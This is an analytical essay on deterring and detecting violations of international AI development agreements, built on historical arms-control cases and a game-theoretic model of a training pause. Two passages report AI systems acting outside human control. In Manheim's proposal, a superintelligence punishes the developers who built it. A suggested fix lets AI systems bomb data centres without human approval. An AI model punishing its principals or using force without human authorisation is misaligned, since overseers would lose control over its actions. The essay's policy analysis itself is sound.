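The Soviet Union reversed one serious violation without a war. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. A nationwide defence would need large radars that take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In the summer of 1983 the United States discovered an early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

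Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, though it was badly designed for that. Former Soviet officials later said they had passed over a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, because building on permafrost would have been expensive. They had expected the Americans to find the radar quickly but treat it as a technicality. Near-certain detection did not deter them because they expected few consequences.

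The United States instead insisted for six years that the radar be dismantled. Mikhail Gorbachev's government offered to stop work if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty, then to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States refused all three offers. A Soviet official conceded in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar broke the treaty. Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions, but his government did not publicly admit the violation until 23 October. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze describes the station as "big as an Egyptian pyramid" and accepts that it "directly and openly violated" the treaty.

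The United States did little to punish the violation, and Koch and colleagues find no American response aimed specifically at the Soviet radar. In March 1987 Ronald Reagan called compliance with existing agreements an essential condition for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later anyway. The American delegation made a firmer threat in August 1988, declaring new nuclear agreements "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Gorbachev wanted those agreements, better relations and lower military spending much more than he wanted an unfinished radar.

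North Korea's leaders, by contrast, believed their survival was at stake. Koch and colleagues suspect that such differences in stakes and resolve matter more than anything else. In three of the four cases they studied, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other states cared about stopping it. Krasnoyarsk was the exception. It was also the only purely bilateral case, so Washington did not have to persuade allies who took the violation less seriously. Since Koch and colleagues chose only cases of cheating, their study cannot show how often fear of a response deterred it.

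### What detection achieves on its own

Even where punishment failed, detection gave other countries time to prepare. The IAEA found the plutonium discrepancy 14 years before North Korea's first test, and without that warning the freeze might not have happened. Roberts recommends that countries respond to chemical and biological violations partly with better defences, since the United States was not going to rebuild its biological weapons arsenal in response to Russian cheating.

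Exposure can also damage a violator's reputation and strengthen its critics at home. In 1991 the US Senate warned that, before voting on START I, it would consider whether the Krasnoyarsk radar was gone. Shevardnadze used the radar to argue that the Soviet parliament should have more say over military decisions. Koch and colleagues think that Gorbachev's policy of openness made secret violations harder to sustain. These pressures are much weaker on a government that faces no free press or independent parliament and has little interest in future treaties.

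Publicising a violation can make matters worse if nobody acts on it, because honest members learn that a rival is cheating and that they could probably get away with it too. American leaders have sometimes kept quiet about nuclear violations they considered irreversible, for fear that other states would follow. Roberts warned in 2001 that if North Korea and Iraq both kept forbidden weapons, other governments might conclude that treaties would not protect them and start secret programmes as a precaution.

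### Penalties for a forbidden training run

If State B caught State A doing a forbidden training run, State B would have to respond much faster than governments did in the earlier cases.

| Case | Violation found | Penalty or remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | IAEA board finds a breach, April 1993 | First UN sanctions, July 2006 | 13 years |
| Syria | Joint investigation blames the government, August 2016 | Loss of OPCW voting rights, April 2021 | Nearly 5 years |
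| INF Treaty | US announces a violation, July 2014 | US withdrawal, August 2019 | 5 years |
| Krasnoyarsk | US discovers the radar, summer 1983 | Soviet agreement to dismantle it, September 1989 | 6 years |

A's run could be over in 29 days. A single government can act faster than that, as the United States did when it struck Syria within three days of the attack on Khan Shaykhun. But the world had seen pictures of the victims there, whereas B might have only a suspicious power reading.

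Economic sanctions would work slowly. They helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but North Korea withstood them, and they weaken when countries outside the coalition keep trading. Governments can shorten the political decision by agreeing on penalties in advance, as they did in the 2015 Iran deal with a "snapback" of sanctions that no veto could stop, but they could still argue for months about the evidence. A coalition might be easier to form than it was against North Korea. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations because the violations did not endanger them, whereas a sufficiently dangerous AI model would threaten every country. Other governments would still have to agree that the model was dangerous.

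Losing access to chips would hit A's AI industry more directly. But it would not stop a run on chips that A already owned, which would keep working for years, so its value lies in deterring A beforehand. The United States and friendly countries can threaten China with a cut-off far more easily than China can threaten them, because they have most of the firms that make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them. However, Washington cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell to China. A treaty could create new leverage by giving members access to chips for as long as they complied.

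B's threat to resume its own development is easier to believe, because B needs nobody's permission and many of its companies would be eager to start. But this restorative response would start late and bring back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. If B signed because it thought such models were too dangerous for anyone to build, building a second one would add to the danger. B could limit itself to defensive work, such as fixing security flaws before A's model found them, but this restraint would probably not last once B knew it was behind.

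### The threat of sabotage

Sabotage could in principle keep A from making the gain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a version of this idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed earlier that year in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to overwhelming superiority in AI could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither would try for a decisive lead. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states announce their escalation steps, build data centres far from cities, and let others see more of what happens inside them.

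A large advantage of the plan over the responses to North Korea and Syria is that no council has to approve it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that great powers would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, because none would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, accepts that this is the right problem but doubts that the proposal would produce stable deterrence.

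Much of the criticism concerns the trigger for sabotage. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no comparably clear red lines and that rivals have a limited view of each other's progress. If B attacked after a single alarm from the check in the earlier example, about 85% of its targets would be data centres that had done nothing forbidden, but if it waited until it was certain, the training run might be over. A threat of sabotage therefore also works better with a definite cap and regular inspections, which would make the trigger much clearer.

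Problems with attribution can also obscure the message B means to send. A may mistake a corrupted training run for an ordinary software fault and learn nothing about B's resolve, or it may blame a third country. MIRI also questions whether sabotage could stop progress at all. Bombs destroy chips, but A's researchers would still know their methods, and a copy of a half-trained model fits on a few disks.

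Escalation is the more frightening objection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI could improve surveillance and make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power. Proponents call physical attack a last resort, but the better a state protects its data centres, the sooner its rival runs out of other options.

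Past uses of force give them mixed support. Koch and colleagues think the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement to comply for authoritarian governments and for states that signed under duress. They also judge that the 1998 bombing of Iraq was counterproductive, and that the 2003 invasion settled whether Iraq had complied, but with enormous losses. In 1994 North Korea, the violator, gained from the fear of war.

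### Punishment beyond proportion

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026), published on 13 October, proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks an AI treaty should lose more than would be proportionate to the advantage gained. A disproportionate penalty can be justified as a deterrent when punishment is unlikely. If a violator has a 90% chance of keeping its gain and a 10% chance of losing it and suffering a penalty, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain for cheating to leave the violator worse off on average.

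Manheim makes the unusual suggestion that a future AI system could itself punish the people who violated an agreement to build it. If a state secretly built a superintelligence that broadly shared human values, the system would probably have learned about the agreement from its training data and would understand treachery. It might refuse to reward the people who had broken their word to create it, or might punish them. If it did not share human values well enough to care, building it would have been even more foolish. Either way, a potential violator would have less reason to expect to benefit. Manheim claims only that this would shift incentives "at least marginally", not that it would ensure safety.

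The proposal to train AI systems to punish developers who build them in violation of an agreement would remove some of the usual obstacles to enforcement. No inspectors would have to identify the developers, no veto could protect them, and they could hardly threaten the system with war. But the punishment would come only after the agreement had failed to prevent the system from being built. This training could also make AI systems harder to control, which is the danger the agreement is supposed to reduce.

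Deterrence also depends on what the violator believes beforehand. A government might remove references to the agreement from the training data, or train the system to obey its owners regardless of what they had promised others. Manheim considers such an obedient system untrustworthy and thinks building one is self-defeating. A government confident that it could control the system would probably disagree, and it would also be among the most tempted to cheat.

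## A worked model of detection, response and consent

Before signing an AI agreement, a country has to judge how likely it is to detect cheating, whether it would respond in time, and whether the benefits outweigh what it gives up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these judgements in a model of two countries that pause development of more capable AI. Most of its numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the parts interact. They also let a reader remove one element of the agreement at a time and calculate what is left.

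### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan intends the model as a test for Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. *AI 2040* recommends the plan rather than predicting it. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, researchers use the existing models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

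Each country would keep its chips in data centres that the other could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, says the planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. They think a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The author thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses.

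Gan examines one way it could collapse, in which one country secretly resumes development, hoping to gain a decisive lead before the other can respond. This is called a breakout, and the response window is the time during which a response would still help.

### Four outcomes

Each country can pause or advance, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives their value to one country, in arbitrary units and before the cost of monitoring:

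| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | Cooperation: 2.5 | Waiting: 0.6 |
| This country advances | Unanswered breakout: 3.2 | Race: 1.0 |

Gan builds these numbers from simpler assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one achieves an unanswered breakout and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Therefore:

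- Cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- A breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

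### The least monitoring that deters and the most that both will pay for

Suppose the countries have agreed to pause, and each will restart its programme if it catches the other cheating. A country gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 from a successful breakout. If the breakout fails, it starts a race and the country loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

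Restarting is only a restorative response, which Iklé considered a poor deterrent. It is enough to deter violations in Gan's model because both countries benefit from the agreement and a violator would lose that benefit. A country that got little from the pause would have much less to lose.

Detection also has to happen within the response window. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that the monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and let *w* be the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in time is *e* to the power −*mw*. Writing *C*, *T* and *R* for the values of cooperation, breakout and a race, a country will comply if

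*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*.

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m* ≥ *ξ* ÷ *w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)].

The quantity *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. Here it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the countries need at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a secret programme would run for an average of 31 months before anyone found it.

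Monitoring costs money, and either country can refuse to sign. Gan sets the cost to each country at *η* = 27 units for every finding a month. Signing is worthwhile only if cooperation, after this cost, is still worth at least as much as a race:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ *η* = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056.

An agreement is therefore possible at any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 findings a month. At the lower rate, monitoring reduces each country's payoff from cooperation by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.

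But a 32% chance of detection is inadequate by the usual standard for verification, since 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. The agreement works only because countries that do this calculation decide not to try. If one of them is overconfident, or values control more than its rival supposed, the monitoring will probably miss its breakout. Even at the highest intensity that both would accept, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and lower each country's payoff by 5.2 units, more than twice what cooperation is worth to it.

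### Taking away monitoring

Without monitoring, a breakout yields a payoff of 3.2 and compliance yields 2.5, so the pause collapses into a race. A threshold without verification therefore has no value in this model.

That result depends on how much the countries want control. In the model, control is worth four times as much as survival, but Gan had no evidence for that figure. If it were worth less than twice as much, with everything else unchanged, cooperation would be worth more than a breakout and the countries would have no reason to cheat. The United States was in roughly that position when it gave up biological weapons. The model therefore gives a figure for how strong the temptation to cheat must be before thresholds need verification, but it does not settle whether they need it.

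### Taking away the response

Suppose monitoring is perfect but the honest country does nothing with what it learns. A breakout still yields 3.2, as it would at any level of monitoring.

Once the honest country has caught its rival cheating, it gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It would therefore restart, so its threat to do so is credible. But restarting also makes a catastrophe more likely. If a race carried more than about a 53% risk of catastrophe, instead of the 40% assumed here, the country would do better to wait and its threat would not be credible.

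Some people who propose pauses think the risk is higher than that. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed as an example. Gan's simulation of AI development starts from this figure and gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if two countries race. At that level of danger, the leading country would rather wait than restart, so at first it can't deter its rival by threatening to restart. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

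A milder danger does not help much. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from the pause that they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps them willing until month 5.3. The agreement lasts longest when both governments think a race would be very dangerous but probably not fatal.

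Plan A has a harsher response than restarting. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, calls the mechanism Mutually Assured Compute Destruction in its critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep working. If one country cheated, the other would cut off its chips and destroy its data centres.

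The critique's main objection is that nobody might carry out the threat. China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own, along with much of both countries' new industry. It could avoid those losses by racing instead. The cheating country could also copy its model to a safe place before an attack. One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would then lead to disaster.

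### Adding an outsider

Gan's model has only two countries, so it doesn't directly cover a non-party. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses its formulas. Suppose a third country keeps developing AI during the pause and ends up with half of the control that the two members would otherwise have had, so each member's share falls from 50% to 25%. Suppose also that the third country is too far behind to matter if either member advances at full speed, so the values of a breakout and a race stay the same.

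Cooperation is now worth 0.9 × (1 + 1) − 0.2 = 1.6. The temptation *ξ* rises to ln(2.2 ÷ 0.6), or 1.30, and both limits on monitoring move in the wrong direction:

| | Two countries only | With the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperation | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Least monitoring that deters, findings a month | 0.032 | 0.108 |
| Most that both will pay for, findings a month | 0.056 | 0.022 |

The members need more than three times as much monitoring and are willing to pay for less than half as much, so they cannot agree. They could agree only if monitoring cost about a fifth of what Gan assumes. Even a much weaker outsider would prevent the agreement, because the agreement fails at the start once each member's share of control falls from 50% to 43%.

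On these assumptions, the outsider weakens both deterrence and consent by making it less attractive to keep the agreement, even though it doesn't help anyone cheat. The example overstates this effect if members could slow the outsider down, for instance by refusing to sell it chips.

### The clock

An agreement that works at the start may fail later, even if neither country cheats, because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause.

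In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version with steady research, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*,

where *δ* is the fraction of the gap that learning closes each month and *u* is how many times faster the follower progresses by learning than by its own research at the start. If *δ* is 0.132 and *u* is 3.9, the answer is 12 months.

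The more chips the follower has, the faster it can do its own research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years of honest pausing, the follower could therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the beginning. The visible gap between the countries' models would be the same, but a secret programme would close it in less than half the time:

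| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, findings a month | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement fails when cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 available from racing. That happens at month 18.9, when the window drops below 6.9 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). The countries could still deter a breakout after that, but neither would consider it worthwhile.

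Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the window they need to 3.4 months. Cooperation then lasts at least until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By that point the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed in time, and the model no longer applies. If the cost doubles instead, the agreement cannot begin.

Slow responses also make the last workable date earlier. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. A delay of a little over five months makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. The responses to North Korea, Syria and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk all took years.

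The agreement can last somewhat longer if the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader during the pause and inspectors confirm it. Cooperation then becomes less risky and a breakout less tempting. Gan estimates that this would extend the agreement to month 25.5 if monitoring costs stayed the same. The extra inspections would offset some of that gain, and would offset all of it if they raised monitoring costs by 27%.

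### How the clock might run in Plan A

The limit of 18.9 months is well short of the 60 months that Plan A's pause is meant to last, but Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year. A supplement to Plan A that Forethought quotes has computing power growing by only about 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. A rough recalculation with Gan's equations, keeping the initial window at 12 months, puts the last workable date near month 34 for growth at the top of that range and near month 50 for growth in the middle.

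Gan also assumes that a cheating follower resumes its entire programme in secret. If audits left it only the hidden 1.5% of its chips, catching up from the start of the pause would take roughly two years instead of 12 months. Good inspections would limit what a cheating follower could do as well as make it easier to detect.

Other features of Plan A would shorten the window. The plan makes new training methods public and lets China acquire more than half as much computing power as the United States. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind, has half the leader's computing power and has nothing left to learn from the leader catches up in 6.0 months, which is too short for an agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring. Two equal countries do better only if a breakout needs a long lead to be decisive. They can cooperate until month 12.4 if the lead must be 12 months, but not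 at all if six months is enough.

Forethought raises a similar worry based on a different argument, and its figures are more alarming. It expects computing power under Plan A to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast, so a year's progress could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors could not then rely on monthly findings. The critique suggests first limiting the growth of computing power, which would directly slow any runaway progress, and allowing careful progress in software. However, better software is easier to leak to secret projects than chips are.

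### Assumptions behind the dates

The direction of change in the model is more reliable than its dates. As long as computing power grows and speeds up research, a secret programme will need less and less time to close a fixed gap. The dates also depend on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, which Gan chose for illustration. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from pausing, and the last workable date would come earlier, at month 10.8.

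It is also unclear why overtaking a paused leader should matter. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader never notices the breakout and waits the full 36 months. The follower passes it, but the leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout has a payoff of 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

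The model has no false alarms, which real inspectors would have to deal with. If false alarms gave the pause a 10% chance of collapsing into a race, cooperation would be worth 2.35 and, with everything else unchanged, the last workable date would fall to about month 8. The model also counts only the resources that inspections use. It leaves out the secrets they could reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

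Enough monitoring makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A country that expects its rival to advance will get a payoff of 1.0 by advancing too. If it pauses and relies on a 32% chance of detecting the rival's advance in time, it can expect only about 0.73. Two countries could sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and still race because each expects the other to.

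## When important actors stay outside

Gan considers only two countries, but a real agreement can fail because of states that never signed it. The number of members is a poor guide to this risk. The economist Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that nearly every country joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and all members complied, because it did not require any country to cut emissions.

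A state or firm outside an agreement matters if it could build the banned technology itself, sell violators equipment they cannot make, or host their work beyond inspectors' reach. A country may matter in only one of these ways. The Netherlands trains few leading AI models, but ASML makes its chip-printing machines there. Malaysia designs no leading AI chips but hosts large data centres. South Sudan has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its absence makes little difference to anyone's security.

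Such outsiders can undermine enforcement. Suppose A and B cap training and agree to stop selling chips to a violator. If C also makes chips, A can break the cap and buy from C, so the only penalty is paying C's higher price. If C trains large models itself, its companies can win customers from those in A and B, and its armed forces may gain too. A and B then lose more each month by staying in the agreement, until one demands a looser cap or leaves and the other has little reason to stay. In the earlier extension of Gan's model, an outsider that took half of the members' control was enough to prevent any agreement.

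But C must have enough chips to sell, or be close enough to the frontier to matter. A and B must also lose more from C's progress than they gain from each other's restraint.

### Battleships and the escalator clause

The naval treaties between the world wars at first included nearly every important naval power. In Washington in February 1922, the five leading naval powers agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

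The members then competed to build cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy would not accept such caps. Britain worried that its neighbours would keep building while its own fleet was capped. The negotiators therefore added an escalator clause. If a country outside the caps built ships that threatened a member's security, the member could exceed its own cap, and the other members could expand in proportion.

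Many Japanese officers resented the Washington treaty's ratio, which kept their navy smaller than the American and British ones. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement after failing to win parity. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March, but it limited only the size and guns of each ship, not the size of their fleets. Japan refused to disclose what it was building. In June 1938 the three members used the new treaty's escalator clause to raise the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons. By then Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

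The escalator clause saved members from choosing between the treaty and their own safety, but it let a country outside the treaty determine how strict the limit was. The original breakdown, however, came from a member, Japan, which left because it disliked its own ratio. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, but it would have to work much faster. Rivals had time to respond to a battleship because it took several years to build, while C could finish a large training run in weeks.

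### The Khan network

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, which took effect in 1970, and all three built nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, several countries that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. The group needed the countries that could supply a bomb programme, so it included France even though France did not join the NPT until 1992.

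Pakistan found a way around such controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, all NPT members at the time. The network bought parts from European firms, ordered others from a factory in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, so it also relied on companies in member states.

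In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan had not violated the NPT because it had never joined. That April the UN Security Council ordered all states, including those outside the treaty, to control exports that could help terrorists and smugglers obtain nuclear weapons.

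The NPT has nevertheless survived with some states outside it. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. This counts against the strong claim that one capable state outside an agreement makes enforcement pointless. One reason the treaty survived is that Pakistan has far more to fear from an Indian bomb than Mexico does. If an AI model could endanger every country, they would all find it much harder to ignore an outsider that built one.

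The suppliers also reduced the benefits of joining the treaty when they agreed in 2008 to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, even though India remained outside the treaty and kept its weapons.

### The test-ban treaty's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. To keep any important state from staying outside, the negotiators listed 44 countries that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India objected to being listed and refused to sign. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but it has never taken effect. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, the treaty lacked ratification from nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

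The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but most of the 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned for its monitoring network are operating. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. However, inspectors cannot visit the site of a suspicious tremor until the treaty takes effect.

In the 25 years after Pakistan's tests of May 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may have helped by making a test more embarrassing, but several nuclear powers had already stopped testing before it opened for signature in 1996, and they had large stores of data from earlier explosions. The treaty could not take effect until 44 listed states had ratified it. This rule protected each of them from having to accept a permanent ban while a rival remained free to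 test, but it also gave each of them a veto, and the treaty included little reward for joining and no penalty for refusing.

### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the UN has joined it. Barrett's work on treaties helps explain why.

No authority above states can enforce an environmental agreement. Barrett (1994) argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such an agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members do better by staying and outsiders gain nothing by joining. A simplified example shows how limited such an agreement can be. Suppose 100 countries share a polluted sea. Cleaning up costs a country 4.5 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit.

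- If all 100 clean up, each gains 100 − 4.5 = 95.5.
- If five clean up, each of the five gains 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. If one of them leaves, the other four would pay 4.5 for a benefit of 4, so they stop too. Nobody has a reason to leave.
- A sixth country already gets 5 for nothing. Joining would give it 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.

An agreement among all 100 countries would be far better for everyone, but it would not last, because a country that left would save 4.5 and lose only 1. The other 99 could threaten to start polluting again, but that would hurt them more than it would hurt the country that left.

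The Montreal Protocol changed these incentives by banning members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members. Suppose joining costs each of 100 countries 10 units, and each country also loses 0.25 units of trade for every country on the other side of the ban. When 69 others have joined, joining costs a country 10 + 30 × 0.25 = 17.5, and staying out costs 69 × 0.25 = 17.25. When 70 others have joined, joining costs 17.25 and staying out costs 17.5. From then on, every remaining country does better by joining, even if it cares nothing about the ozone layer.

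Getting to that point is difficult because the earliest members would lose by joining. A minimum-participation clause removes this risk. If the treaty in the example took effect only after 71 countries had ratified it, a country could ratify early without being bound while most others stayed out. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This rule measured participation mainly by capability and gave no small country a veto.

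Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because a ban would have protected members from "leakage", in which production moves to countries without limits. The protocol also capped each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not comply by closing its factories and importing CFCs. Poor countries had more time to comply, and rich countries covered their costs through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

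The ozone problem was unusually favourable to cooperation because ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also had a minimum-participation clause, but it had no comparable penalty for staying out. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan worried about leakage and would join only if they received generous credit for their forests. The other members accepted a weaker limit to keep them, but Canada later missed its target and withdrew.

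Barrett concludes that a treaty has to secure participation, compliance and a substantial change in behaviour together, since securing one often makes the others harder to achieve. Severe trade penalties can increase participation, but countries may be reluctant to impose them, and countries that had no part in setting the rules may retaliate.

A coalition could sell AI chips only to its members, as the Montreal Protocol required for CFCs, and few countries could replace the supply. MIRI's draft treaty also has rules for non-parties. But while the ban on CFC trade would have protected members' industries from foreign competition, members' chipmakers would lose some customers under a ban on chip sales. Members would accept that loss only if they feared outsiders' models enough.

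### How few countries might be enough

AI agreements have an advantage over climate agreements because a few countries have most of the computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. The United States, China and the few places that supply chips and chipmaking machines could together control most of what an agreement needs to limit.

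China cannot easily replace foreign suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million much better ones. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese firms made for it that year, it would reach only about 11%.

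These percentages measure how well China could do in a race. To break a cap, however, a country needs only enough chips for one large run. The chip in the earlier examples is roughly equal to an H100, so the same arithmetic applies:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's expected output in 2026 | 23 million | 3 hours |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 | 3 days |
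| Chips smuggled into China through 2025, central estimate | 660,000 | 4 days |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 10 days |

Nobody could link all these chips into one cluster, and Huawei's software would waste more of their capacity than Nvidia's does. But a ninth of Huawei's output for one year would be enough for a cluster of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A coalition without China might therefore stay well ahead of China but could not stop it from training models above the cap.

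### Smuggled chips and borrowed data centres

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total computing power, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000, although courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company.

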